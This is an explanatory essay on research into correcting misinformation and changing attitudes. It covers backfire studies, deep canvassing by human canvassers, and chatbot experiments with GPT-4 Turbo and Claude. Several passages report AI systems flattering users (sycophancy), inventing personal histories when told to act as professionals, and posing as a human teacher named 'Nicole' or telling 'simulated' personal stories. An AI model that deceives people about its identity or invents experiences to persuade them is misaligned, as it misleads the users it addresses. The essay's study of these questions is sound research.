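# Empathy, Rapport and Nonjudgmental Listening in AI Disagreement

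## What it means for an AI to disagree well

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. People bring these chatbots opinions as well as questions, and some of the opinions rest on factual mistakes. The chatbot may then simply agree or flatter, which researchers call sycophancy when it comes at the expense of the truth. Or it may offer a correction, which tells the person that a belief is false or poorly supported, and why.

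An AI can correct someone with a blunt rebuttal, which states the disagreement and the evidence without trying to listen, concede or soften. It can also start by asking how the person came to the view, granting what is right in it, or expressing concern. Canvassers, counsellors and psychologists developed most of these gentler techniques for conversations between people. Experiments can test whether they improve an AI's corrections, though the answer depends on what the correction is meant to achieve.

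Consider a mother who tells a chatbot that she will not give her daughter the measles vaccine, because her nephew received an autism diagnosis weeks after his. The vaccine is MMR, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella together. Her suspicion has a known origin: a 1998 paper by Wakefield and colleagues in the medical journal *The Lancet*. According to *Countering False Beliefs* (2017), the belief has outlived repeated demonstrations that the link is bogus, and Donald Trump reinforced it in a national debate in September 2015. A blunt rebuttal might read:

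> The MMR vaccine does not cause autism. The idea comes from a 1998 paper with serious flaws in its methods, and large studies since then have found no link. Children get the first dose at about the age when signs of autism start to show, so some diagnoses will follow the shot by coincidence. Your nephew's case is not evidence that the vaccine caused his autism. Without the vaccine, your daughter is at risk of measles, which can cause pneumonia, brain damage and death.

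The reply is accurate and answers the reason she gave, but it doesn't acknowledge her fear for her daughter or what the diagnosis meant to her family.

### Why people expected bluntness to fail

Part of the worry is defensiveness. A woman who reads that she is wrong about her child's safety may feel accused of being a bad mother and put her effort into defending herself. Psychologists also describe reactance, in which people who feel pressure on their freedom to decide move toward the opposite position. If she reacts this way, she will refuse more firmly the more forcefully the chatbot argues.

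People can engage in motivated reasoning without being hostile. *Tea Party Health Narratives and Belief Polarization* describes it as reasoning toward a conclusion one already wants. People look for information that supports their view, argue against information that contradicts it, and find the supporting evidence more convincing. Strong evidence does not necessarily prevent this. When people cannot easily refute a correction, they may give it less weight, according to the review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*. The mother, for example, could accept that the studies exist and still give more weight to her nephew.

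The most alarming prediction was the backfire effect, in which a correction leaves people believing the false claim more strongly than before. It comes from five experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran with undergraduates in 2005 and 2006 and published in 2010. Students read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some versions included a passage debunking it. In the best-known case, described in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, the article quoted President Bush implying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction at the time of the 2003 invasion, and the correction cited an official report that found no stockpiles and no weapons programme. Conservatives who read the correction agreed with the claim more strongly than those who did not.

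The backfire effect became famous in a form that Nyhan and Reifler never defended. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, notes that backfire appeared in only two of the five experiments and now calls it "extremely rare in practice". Even the Iraq result did not hold up when Nyhan and Reifler tested it again in 2006. That time, according to *Processing political misinformation*, the correction moved conservatives toward the truth. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later looked for backfire and found, as Flynn and Li summarize in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, that people are more likely to use new information to update their beliefs than to argue against it.

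Vaccines had seemed a special case. In 2017 Pluviano and colleagues gave people a list of vaccine myths, each paired with the facts, and a week later those readers believed more strongly in the autism link than a comparison group did. One explanation was that a correction has to repeat the myth, and repetition makes a claim feel truer. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the test with the same materials and 380 people in Britain, compared with 120 people in the original. They also tested a list of myths labelled as myths, without the facts, which should have been the version most likely to backfire. No version increased misconceptions, either immediately or a week later, and the myths-and-facts list reduced them. The participants read fact sheets and few were firm refusers, so we can't tell from the study how this mother would react to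 a chatbot, but it removes the main reason for thinking that plain facts about MMR would make matters worse.

Correcting a false claim may do little good, even when it does no harm. Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of 75 studies of science misinformation, found an average benefit so close to zero that it could be due to chance. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues argue in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that the method produced this result. The pooled studies made two different comparisons. One was whether people who saw a correction believed the false claim less than people who saw only the claim. The other was whether they still believed it more than people who had never seen it. A correction can reduce belief without fully undoing the claim's effect, so averaging the two comparisons can hide a real benefit. Chan and Albarracín answered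 in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that combining unlike effects is normal in meta-analysis and that they had adjusted for the overlap. Butler and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument on whether correcting someone works better than leaving the claim alone, which is the relevant question here.

The harder problem is that the effects of corrections fade. Nyhan gives the example of Barack Obama's birth certificate. After its release in April 2011, more Americans accepted that Obama was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level.

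### What counts as success

Nearly all of this research tests whether people end up with more accurate beliefs. People who want an AI to disagree well may also care about other things.

| Outcome | What a researcher might ask or record | In the mother's case |
|---|---|---|
| A more accurate belief | How likely is it that this claim is true? | She thinks it less likely that MMR causes autism |
| A changed issue attitude | Do you favour or oppose this practice or policy? | She looks more kindly on vaccinating children |
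| Less dislike of opponents | How warmly do you feel toward people on the other side? | She thinks better of parents who vaccinate |
| Trust in the speaker | How fair and accurate was the source? | She regards the chatbot as honest about health |
| Willingness to talk again | Would you continue this conversation? | She comes back with her next question |
| A changed action | What did the person go on to do? | Her daughter gets the vaccine |

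Political scientists call dislike of the other side affective polarization, to keep it apart from disagreement over the issue itself.

A person can change on one of these outcomes without changing on another, so Ecker and colleagues measured belief in the autism link, worry about side effects and reluctance to vaccinate with separate sets of seven questions. Nyhan reports the same pattern in politics, where people sometimes accept a corrected fact but keep their opinion, for instance by assigning the blame differently. The mother might give up the autism claim and still refuse to vaccinate. The vaccine-attitude questionnaire that Ecker and colleagues used also covers unforeseen future effects, commercial profiteering and a preference for natural immunity, none of which the blunt rebuttal addresses.

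A correction can reduce someone's trust in its source without changing their belief. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues showed 1,372 people a piece of misinformation about gun control, followed by a correction from an automated fact-checker. People's prior beliefs affected both how they responded to the correction and how accurate they thought the fact-checker was. Someone who protects a belief by judging the source less accurate will presumably listen to it less next time.

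Beliefs and feelings sometimes improve together. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports an experiment with 1,224 American adults who endorsed such a theory. A debunking conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief in the theory and raised favourability toward Jews among participants who had started out unfavourable.

A technique can help with one outcome and not another because of how it works. Evidence about MMR bears on whether MMR causes autism. Patient listening doesn't provide that evidence, but it may change how the mother feels about the conversation and whether she returns to it. Vaccination also depends on other things, such as an appointment and perhaps the other parent's consent. So a blunt rebuttal might weaken her belief but end the conversation for good, while a warm talk might leave her willing to talk again without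 changing her belief. Which result is better depends partly on whether there will be a second conversation.

### How an AI belief-change experiment runs

The experiment that set the pattern for this field tested factual argument on believers in conspiracy theories, where expectations for it were especially low. Many psychologists held that such theories satisfy needs for control, certainty or a sense of uniqueness, so facts would do little to change believers' minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected a simpler reason why debunking fails. Believers often know a great deal about their theory and differ in the evidence that persuades them, so a generic debunking doesn't address their actual reasons. A language model could respond to each person's own reasons.

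1. The participant describes, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they find credible and the evidence for it.
2. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, condenses the description into a short statement.
3. The participant rates that statement from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers keep only people who rate it at 50 or above.
4. A random draw assigns the participant to a conversation about the theory or to one about an unrelated topic.
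5. The two exchange three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average. For people in the first group, the model has their reasons and rating from the start and has instructions to persuade them out of the belief.
6. The participant rates the same statement again.

Participants knew they were talking with an AI, which the researchers had presented as neutral. Whether persuasion is fair under these conditions depends on what counts as manipulation, which a later section discusses. In the mother's case, the statement might be "The MMR vaccine causes autism in some children", and the model would start by discussing her nephew.

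The people who discuss an unrelated topic are the control group, included because ratings can drift without any persuasion. If a study admits only high scorers, some of them will have been unusually confident that day, and their second rating will tend to be lower whatever happens in between. Both groups share that drift, so subtracting the control group's change from the other group's leaves the effect of the conversation.

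*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports a later run of the same procedure. Average belief among people who discussed their theory with the model fell 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 0-to-100 scale. Press reports often give the drop as a share of the starting level, which here is about 18 percent. The control group fell by 1.4 points, so the effect is 13.2 points.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide such a difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings spread around the average. The result is the effect size *d*. The standard deviation before the conversation was about 15 points, so *d* is 13.2 divided by 15, or 0.88. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

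That rule needs some care here because the procedure excludes everyone who starts below 50, which narrows the spread of starting ratings and makes *d* bigger. With a spread of 30 points, the same 13.2-point change would yield a *d* of only 0.44. The disputed average in Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis was a *d* of 0.11, but it came from studies with different samples and measures, so the gap between 0.11 and 0.88 exaggerates how much better the AI conversations did. When two studies use the same scale, it is safer to compare changes in points.

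### The 2024 result

In the first of the two original experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group (*d* = 1.15). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (*d* = 0.79). Treated participants lost about a fifth of their initial belief in both experiments. In the first, more than a quarter of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 percent of controls. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who rated their theory as highly as possible for importance to their worldview. The model does not appear to have relied on false claims to persuade people. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of its claims true, 0.8 percent misleading and none false, according to *EXPERT REACTION* on the science news site Scimex.

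The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant return toward the old belief either time. Even if everyone who didn't answer the follow-up had gone back to their starting rating, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The effects of corrections often fade, so how long this one lasted was as surprising as its size.

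The point estimates above come from the original paper, and their decimals deserve little weight because *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper in 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The authors posted corrected files that September as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, down from 2,190, and the authors still find a reduction of about 20 percent that remained two months later. The effect itself looks solid. Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments, and the 2026 study found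 it again with new participants and a newer model.

The original comparison could not show which part of the conversation produced the effect. The model patiently gave evidence matched to each person's reasons, in an exchange that was usually friendly, while the control group got no correction of any kind. Later experiments separated the effect of the evidence from the effect of how the model delivered it by removing one element at a time.

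## Nonjudgmental listening and personal stories in deep canvassing

In deep canvassing, a canvasser has a long conversation with a voter, listens without judging and exchanges personal stories, hoping to reduce a prejudice or shift a political view. These conversations also combine several techniques, and canvassers and the political scientists who study them had already spent years trying to work out which ones changed people's minds.

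Deep canvassing began after 52 percent of California voters approved a ban on gay marriage in 2008. Dave Fleischer, who founded the Leadership LAB at the Los Angeles LGBT Center, took canvassers into the neighbourhoods where his side had lost most heavily and asked people why they had voted that way. He told the North Carolina news site The Assembly that none of the team's ideas about persuasion worked until canvassers began telling personal stories and asking voters for theirs. When the team called six to nine months later, voters remembered their own stories and that the canvassers had been nice, but they had forgotten the canvassers' stories. Evidence from later experiments went against the idea that voters persuade themselves and that the canvasser's job is to get them talking, which these calls had seemed to support.

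### What nonjudgmental listening is

Nonjudgmental listening means asking for someone's view, showing that you understand it, and not judging them for holding it. The psychologists Guy Itzchakov, Avraham Kluger and Dotan Castro call much the same thing high-quality listening and describe it as "non-judgmental, empathic, and respectful". Kalla and Broockman (2020) applied the idea to canvassing in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*.

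A chatbot that listened in this sense might say to the mother who refuses the measles vaccine because of her nephew's autism, "His diagnosis came only weeks after the shot, and you're frightened of the same thing happening to her. Have I got that right?" This leaves open whether the shot caused anything, whereas "You're right to be suspicious" would be agreement. Silence wouldn't count as listening, since she couldn't tell from it whether the chatbot had followed her. Thanking her for sharing her concerns and moving straight on to the evidence would be polite, but the same reply could have gone to anyone.

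Kalla and Broockman's standard is slightly stricter than this definition, because their canvassers also avoid any negative judgment of the view itself. Canvassers can do that when the subject is immigration policy, but a chatbot correcting a factual mistake has to say at some point that the belief is false. It can withhold judgment of the mother, but not of her claim about MMR.

One reason to listen when trying to persuade someone is that a blunt rebuttal may provoke defensiveness and reactance. Changing one's mind can mean admitting a mistake or siding against one's own party, and condemnation makes both harder. Kalla and Broockman give the example of Hillary Clinton, who in 2016 described many Trump supporters as a "basket of deplorables", a phrase the Trump campaign repeated in its advertisements. A persuader who asks for the other person's view and doesn't condemn it should meet less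 resistance, and the other person may even start to talk themselves into part of the persuader's view.

A separate argument for stories is that they are harder to rebut than statistics and less likely to seem manipulative. A voter who hears that immigrants are only a small share of the population can answer that they will still compete for jobs, but would find it harder to answer an account of one immigrant's life.

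### A conversation at the door

Scripts vary, but a deep canvass usually follows the order below. Most of the details come from the roughly ten-minute conversations in Miami that Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied.

1. The canvasser names an issue and asks where the voter stands, often as a number from 0 to 10. In Miami the issue was a new county law that protected transgender people from discrimination and that voters might later have the chance to repeal.
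2. The canvasser asks for the reasons behind the answer and listens without arguing. The Miami canvassers also explained what "transgender" means and showed a video with arguments on both sides.
3. The two exchange stories. The canvasser talks about a transgender person, who may be the canvasser, and asks about a time when others judged the voter for being different.
4. The canvasser invites the voter to consider whether that experience gives some idea of what transgender people go through.
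5. The canvasser asks for the rating again, or asks whether the conversation changed the voter's mind and how.

Broockman told Scientific American that the canvasser "does very little talking" and compared the role to a therapist's. The voter was supposed to do the mental work.

The second rating is part of the technique, but it is poor evidence that a voter's views have changed. A voter may move a point or two to please a friendly visitor or to end the conversation. Canvassers' impressions are also weak evidence. Melanie Mitchell, who canvassed on abortion for a progressive group in North Carolina in 2024, told The Assembly that she had knocked on more than 3,000 doors in about four months and thought she had shifted the views of about 20 people. She couldn't know what those 20 would have thought without her visit. To measure a visit's effect, researchers need a control group and a survey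 that voters don't connect with the visit.

### Testing deep canvassing on voters

Michael LaCour and Donald Green were the first to report a lasting effect. They wrote in *Science* in 2014 that a doorstep conversation with a gay canvasser changed views of same-sex marriage for at least nine months. *Science* retracted the paper in May 2015 after Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015) reported irregularities in the data, including ratings of gay people whose distribution exactly matched that of an existing national survey.

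Broockman and Kalla then ran the experiment in Miami, with canvassers from the same Los Angeles centre and a Florida group called SAVE. They invited 68,378 registered voters to an online survey that did not mention canvassing, and 1,825 took part. They randomly assigned each household to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. People who answer the door may differ from people who don't, so canvassers visited both groups, and the researchers compared those who answered in one group with those who answered in the other. They followed the 501 people who came to the door, using surveys that mixed a few questions about transgender people with dozens on other subjects.

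The measure that attracted the most attention was the feeling thermometer, on which people rate their warmth toward a group, usually from 0 to 100. The conversations raised warmth toward transgender people by about 10 points, more than the 8.5-point rise in Americans' warmth toward gay men and lesbians from 1998 to 2012. Acceptance was still higher three months later, among both Democrats and Republicans, and canvassers who weren't transgender were effective too. The Assembly reports that one voter in ten changed their attitude, but an average rise of 10 points doesn't show how many people changed, since a few could have moved a long way or many a little.

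A difference in support for the law took longer to appear. Three days and three weeks after the visits, the two groups supported it equally. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so from six weeks on they defined it in the question. The canvassed group was then 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. Next, the researchers showed both groups an attack advertisement from a real campaign against such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the canvassed group was still more supportive, with a gap of 0.40 points after the advertisement and 0.30 at three months. These last two gaps were statistically significant only on one-tailed tests, which test for an effect in a single direction, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the change in warmth.

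The Miami conversations combined information, a video, listening and an exchange of stories. Kalla and Broockman's 2020 paper reports three larger experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first, on unauthorized immigrants, some voters had the full conversation and others had a shortened version that kept the arguments but dropped the nonjudgmental exchange of stories. The full conversation reduced prejudice and opposition to supportive policies for at least four months, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.08, while the shortened version had no detectable effect.

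The other two experiments again addressed attitudes toward transgender people. One found an effect of *d* = 0.08 and included a version in which canvassers shared only other people's stories, on video. The other, conducted by phone, found an effect of *d* = 0.04.

These effects are small. If thermometer ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, a *d* of 0.08 would be 2 points, a fifth of the change in Miami. That may still be worthwhile for a campaign that holds thousands of conversations. According to The Assembly, deep canvassing by phone in the 2020 presidential race produced 3.1 new Biden supporters for every 100 completed calls. The AI conversations about conspiracy theories had a *d* of around 0.8 or more, but they addressed one factual belief, and only people who held it could take part. Canvassers tried to change broad attitudes among whoever opened the door, so the figures don't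 show that facts from an AI are more persuasive than stories from a person.

### Whose story changes attitudes

The shortened conversation failed, but it lacked the listening, the canvasser's stories and the voter's stories all together. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, took the storytelling apart in three field experiments and a survey experiment. They distinguished three strategies:

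- **Analogic perspective-taking:** the voter recalls an experience of their own that resembles the other group's, such as being judged for being different.
- **Vicarious perspective-giving:** the voter gives the perspective of someone in the other group on that person's behalf.
- **Perspective-getting:** the voter hears about the experience of someone in the other group.

When voters heard the story but canvassers left out both prompts for them to speak, the conversations reduced prejudice just as much, and the effect lasted. *Analogic Perspective Taking and Attitudes Toward Political Organizations* (2021) reports a similar result from an experiment with a teachers' union in Iowa, where hearing a story improved attitudes about as much as both hearing and telling one.

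Fleischer's voters remembered telling their own stories, but judging by the experiments, it was probably the canvasser's story, which they forgot, that changed them. Kalla told The Assembly that it doesn't matter who the canvasser is as long as the story is really good. Consistent with this, *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* covers eight experiments and finds no reliable advantage when canvasser and voter are alike in characteristics such as race, age or gender. A chatbot has no life of its own to talk about, but the video version worked with other people's stories. A later section covers chatbots that do the canvassing themselves.

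It is less clear why stories work. Kalla and Broockman measured several psychological changes that could reduce prejudice, found that stories produced them, and concluded that perspective-getting "activates multiple mechanisms". *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) uses their study as an example of a common gap in reasoning. Showing that a story makes voters feel more concern for immigrants and also makes them less prejudiced doesn't establish that the concern reduced the prejudice.

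### The abortion canvass

Deep canvassing has also failed. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2016), in *Testing Theories of Attitude Change with Online Panel Field Experiments*, tested a canvass on abortion with the same kind of disguised survey and estimated a "precise zero", meaning an estimate close to zero with a narrow margin of error. The study would probably have detected a sizeable effect.

The failure of the abortion canvass makes the successes of the others more believable. If canvassed voters hadn't changed their minds and were just giving the answers a nice visitor would have wanted, the abortion canvass should have appeared to work too.

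Nobody has shown why abortion was different. The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, had suggested that this kind of persuasion might work by "pushing at an open door". Attitudes toward transgender rights, a new issue in 2015, were changing fast, and some of the Miami voters may have been about to change their minds anyway. Americans' views on abortion, by contrast, have been steady for decades. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing two topics that differ in many other ways.

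In a 2018 experiment in Maine, Planned Parenthood canvassers listened for a voter's moral values and fitted their message about abortion to them, according to The Assembly. For example, they would tell a voter who talked about fairness that women who end a pregnancy deserve fair treatment. People became more willing to say they would take action, such as writing to Congress, but the results on policy views and stigma were inconclusive. If settled opinions are the obstacle to persuasion, a parent who began worrying about the MMR vaccine last week should be easier to persuade than one who has argued against vaccines for ten years.

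### Separating the story from the listening

By 2023, experiments had shown that a good story from a canvasser could persuade voters even if they didn't tell one of their own. But the canvassers had also listened well, and their stories might not have worked without that. *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly.

Researchers had professional canvassers hold video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans. The subject was unauthorized immigration and, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, specifically whether unauthorized immigrants should pay the lower university fees that states charge their own residents. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser practised high-quality, nonjudgmental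 listening while the participant gave their opinions. This produced four kinds of conversation: story and listening, story alone, listening alone, and neither. The researchers measured attitudes immediately afterwards and again five weeks later.

With four groups, researchers can test whether good listening makes a story more persuasive. They subtract the average attitude of people who didn't hear the story from the average of those who did. If listening makes the story more persuasive, this difference should be larger among people who got good listening than among people who didn't.

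The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes. The change was still present after five weeks, and it was just as large without good listening. People who were listened to well thought better of the canvasser and gave more thought to what they heard. Both effects were supposed to make listening persuasive, but they led to no extra persuasion. If the researchers had measured only these effects, they could easily have reported that listening helps to change minds. This is a clear example of the gap that *Assumption Smuggling* describes.

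The result also suggests a different explanation for the 2020 immigration experiment. The shortened conversation probably failed because it had no story, and leaving out the nonjudgmental listening may have made little difference.

Santoro and colleagues varied whether canvassers listened well but did not test scorn, so their results don't show that contempt is harmless. Their participants had also agreed to a video conversation, whereas a voter on a doorstep can close the door and a chatbot user can close the window. Listening may keep such people around long enough to hear the story, which would help persuasion in a way this design couldn't detect. Better feelings about the persuader are also useful if there will be a second conversation. Patient listening would probably improve the mother's view of the chatbot, but there is little reason here to expect it to make the evidence on MMR more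 convincing to her. A later section covers experiments with chatbots instructed to listen actively while disagreeing.

### When listening alone changes attitudes

Itzchakov, Kluger and Castro reported in 2017 that listening can change attitudes without any story or argument. In four laboratory experiments, people talked to listeners of differing quality about their own attitudes on a range of topics. Speakers who got good listening became more aware of the contradictions in their own views, and their attitudes became less extreme. The proposed explanation is that good listening makes speakers less anxious and therefore less defensive, so they can notice considerations on the other side without having to explain them away.

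This appears to contradict Santoro and colleagues, largely because the two groups of researchers measured different things. A persuasion experiment tests whether attitudes moved in the direction the persuader wanted. Research on extremity measures whether they moved toward the middle, from either side. Suppose two people rate a policy at +3 and −3, and after being heard out they rate it at +2 and −2. Their average rating stays at 0, so a test of persuasion finds no effect, but their average distance from the midpoint falls from 3 to 2, so a test of extremity finds a substantial one.

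This can be a full explanation only if participants started out on both sides, because among people who all oppose a policy, becoming less extreme means becoming more favourable.

The speakers were also doing different things. In the 2017 experiments, the speaker explored a view and the listener had no case to make. In half of the conversations that Santoro and colleagues arranged, the canvasser told a story designed to persuade. Once someone has a vivid story to think about, the extra reflection that listening encourages may add little. That can't be the whole explanation either, because the other half had no story. Whether the two people agree also doesn't seem to matter much, since later laboratory experiments in the same line of research set up disagreements and still found that good listening made speakers less extreme.

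Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The laboratory studies measured attitudes in the same session, just after the speaker had finished thinking aloud. Santoro and colleagues measured them five weeks later, by which time people may have forgotten any contradictions they had noticed in their own views.

The laboratory effect may also be less dependable than the early studies implied. *The effects of listening on speaker and listener while talking about character strengths* reports a large collaborative study in which listening training had only small effects and did not reduce speakers' anxiety, which is the first step in the proposed explanation. But the speakers were discussing their personal strengths, and almost everyone listened well with or without training. Listening may make more difference when the subject is contentious. In *Deep Listening Training to Bridge Divides*,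 Moin and colleagues (2025) studied people from several countries who held opposing attitudes and trained in listening together. Participants reported more closeness and self-insight, and there were signs of attitude change afterwards, but the researchers call their test only "semi-causal".

The most reasonable reading is that good listening can make people less certain of an opinion, at least for a while, but that changing the opinion in a particular direction takes content. In a political disagreement, less certainty may be all that anyone wants. On a factual question, whether it helps depends on whether the person was right to begin with. A mother who goes from certain to unsure that the MMR vaccine causes autism is closer to the truth, but a father who rightly believes it doesn't could become less sure after the same patient conversation and end up further from the truth.

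## Deep canvassing carried out by chatbots

A human canvasser can talk about their own life. A transgender canvasser can describe losing a job, and a voter who has just said something hurtful can see that the canvasser heard it and stayed friendly. A chatbot has never lost a job and doesn't belong to the group the voter is talking about, so it sacrifices nothing by staying patient. Kalla told The Assembly that "the most important story is the canvassers', their personal story", and a chatbot has no such story it can honestly tell.

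A chatbot has no personal experiences to share, but the experiments on human canvassers suggest that this may matter little, since telling other people's stories also changed attitudes. If attitudes change because people hear about someone's experience, a chatbot should be able to retell it.

### Whose story a chatbot can tell

A chatbot can tell a true story about someone else, make one up, or only ask for the user's own story. With the mother who refuses the MMR vaccine, it could describe a real family whose unvaccinated child caught measles, and cite the source. It could claim that its own son spent a week in hospital with measles. Or it could only ask what the months after her nephew's diagnosis were like.

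In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a social media bot that told only other people's stories. They adapted scripts that allies of transgender people had used as canvassers. The bot detected which topic a user had raised and sent a prewritten message about it, so it couldn't make anything up. The bot reduced prejudice in the adjusted estimates, but dropout rates differed between the groups being compared. Under worst-case assumptions about the people who left, the effect could be zero.

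Language models that write their own replies can easily invent a personal history. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), researchers told models to act as professionals, such as an experienced neurosurgeon, and asked how they had gained their knowledge. Some described medical school and surgical residencies.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it presents itself as a person with a life story. They turned training materials from the human canvassing experiments into a prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower in-state fees at state colleges. The chatbot introduced itself to some participants as an AI and to others as Nicole, a 34-year-old second-grade teacher from El Paso. About 2,500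 people talked with one of the two versions. Nicole was no more persuasive than the AI version. On a five-point scale of support, the difference between them was 0.00 points immediately after the conversation and 0.02 points five weeks later.

It isn't clear how many participants believed Nicole was real. The published greeting has the label "AI Assistant" before her introduction, which gave anyone who saw it reason to doubt her. The experiment also didn't compare true stories with invented ones. The version that identified itself as an AI was prompted to use real stories of undocumented students but was given none, so the model had to recall or invent them. Still, the false identity brought no measurable gain. The section on manipulation discusses whether an invented story counts as deception.

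An AI that only asks questions may still influence people's views. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, from Ohio State's Democracy Institute, describes a study in which an AI interviewer asked people to justify their answers on immigration and tariffs. They wrote more than twice as much as people who took an ordinary survey, and their views became slightly more polarized. In the laboratory studies of listening, by contrast, people who talked to a good listener became less extreme. The results may differ because people who have to justify an answer look for reasons to support it, while people exploring a view out loud may notice reasons against it.

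### The experiment on undocumented immigrants

The most direct test of AI deep canvassing is *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, by Costello, Pennycook and colleagues. They randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with a language model in either a deep canvass about undocumented immigrants or a conversation about smartphone preferences. The smartphone conversation had the same structure as the deep canvass, so both groups spent time answering an AI's questions.

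Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed immigration were less prejudiced (*d* = −0.12) and more supportive of pro-immigration policies (*d* = 0.14). Five weeks later, during the polarizing 2024 US election, they still scored 2.56 points lower on a 100-point measure of prejudice (*p* = .005).

Both versions of the paper support a lasting effect, but how much of the initial effect remained is uncertain. The earlier version, *Deep canvassing using AI*, put it at 30 to 40 percent. If prejudice scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, however, the initial *d* of 0.12 would be 3 points, and the remaining 2.56 points would be about 85 percent of that. The two versions may have used different measures or analyses.

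Costello and colleagues also used a language model to help code the transcripts, looking for features that went with larger changes. The strongest predictor, for both prejudice and policy support, was a sequence of three steps:

1. The AI asks about the participant's own experience with immigration.
2. The participant says they have none.
3. The AI tells a concrete story about an immigrant.

Exchanges that contained only information did not predict change.

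This is a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned participants to hear a story. The sequence also depends on what the participant says. Someone with no experience of immigration may hold a weaker opinion and be easier to persuade, whatever the AI does next. A participant who objects that immigrants cost taxpayers money will probably get facts in reply, so the purely informational exchanges may have been mostly with people who were resisting.

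To find out whether the story caused the change, researchers would have to randomly withhold it from some participants. When Santoro and colleagues did this with human canvassers, the story mattered, which makes it more plausible that it mattered here. The sequence also fits the finding that voters don't need to tell a story of their own, since its participants had none to tell.

### How the AI compares with human canvassers

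The AI's immediate effects are slightly larger than the *d* of 0.08 that human canvassers achieved on immigration in 2020. This doesn't show that the AI is the better canvasser, because its participants gave their ratings straight after the conversation, when an effect is usually largest, while the canvassers' voters took a separate survey later. The human effect also lasted at least four months, whereas the AI study followed people for only five weeks.

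Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by randomly assigning people to the chatbot or to a three-minute video in which a teacher explained that he supported lower fees because he had taught excellent students who couldn't afford college. Researchers had already found this story persuasive in the human listening experiment. Compared with an unrelated video, the chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to college benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher's video raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects had faded to 0.21 and 0.20.

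A second experiment compared a newer Claude model with real campaign advertisements that lasted 30 to 60 seconds. They did about equally well on immigration and the minimum wage. On whether transgender people should be able to use the restroom that matches the gender they live as, the advertisement raised support by 0.35 points and the chatbot by 0.21. The chatbot had instructions to listen, ask questions and adapt to objections, which a video can't do, and to name people's emotions, but this gave it no overall advantage. In a large British study, covered in a later section, a deep-canvassing prompt persuaded people less than a plain one.

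A chatbot also has to find people who will talk to it. When Chen and colleagues advertised a conversation on Meta's platforms, the advertisement reached 14,523 accounts and led to 55 conversations in which the user typed anything. After they offered a dollar for taking part, the user still said nothing in 59 percent of the conversations. In Miami, about a quarter of the voters in the study came to the door, although they had already agreed to take a survey. People may also object to being canvassed by an AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in two countries judged political outreach more negatively when an AI carried it out.

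### Fitting the argument to values and identity

A chatbot can tailor its case to each person more cheaply than a canvasser can. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) tried this with moral values, much as Planned Parenthood's canvassers had done in Maine. Participants first filled in a questionnaire on how much they valued care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for transgender rights by appealing to the values each person ranked highest. The prompt followed the stages of a deep canvass and allowed for "personal stories (simulated)".

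The researchers randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to this conversation or to none. Immediately afterwards, the conversation raised warmth toward transgender people by 4 to 5 points out of 100, depending on the analysis. It also made people more willing to sign a petition or share information. A week later, the estimated gain in warmth was about 2 points in most analyses, and chance could explain it. But fewer than half of the participants returned for the follow-up, so the study can't rule out that a substantial part of the effect lasted.

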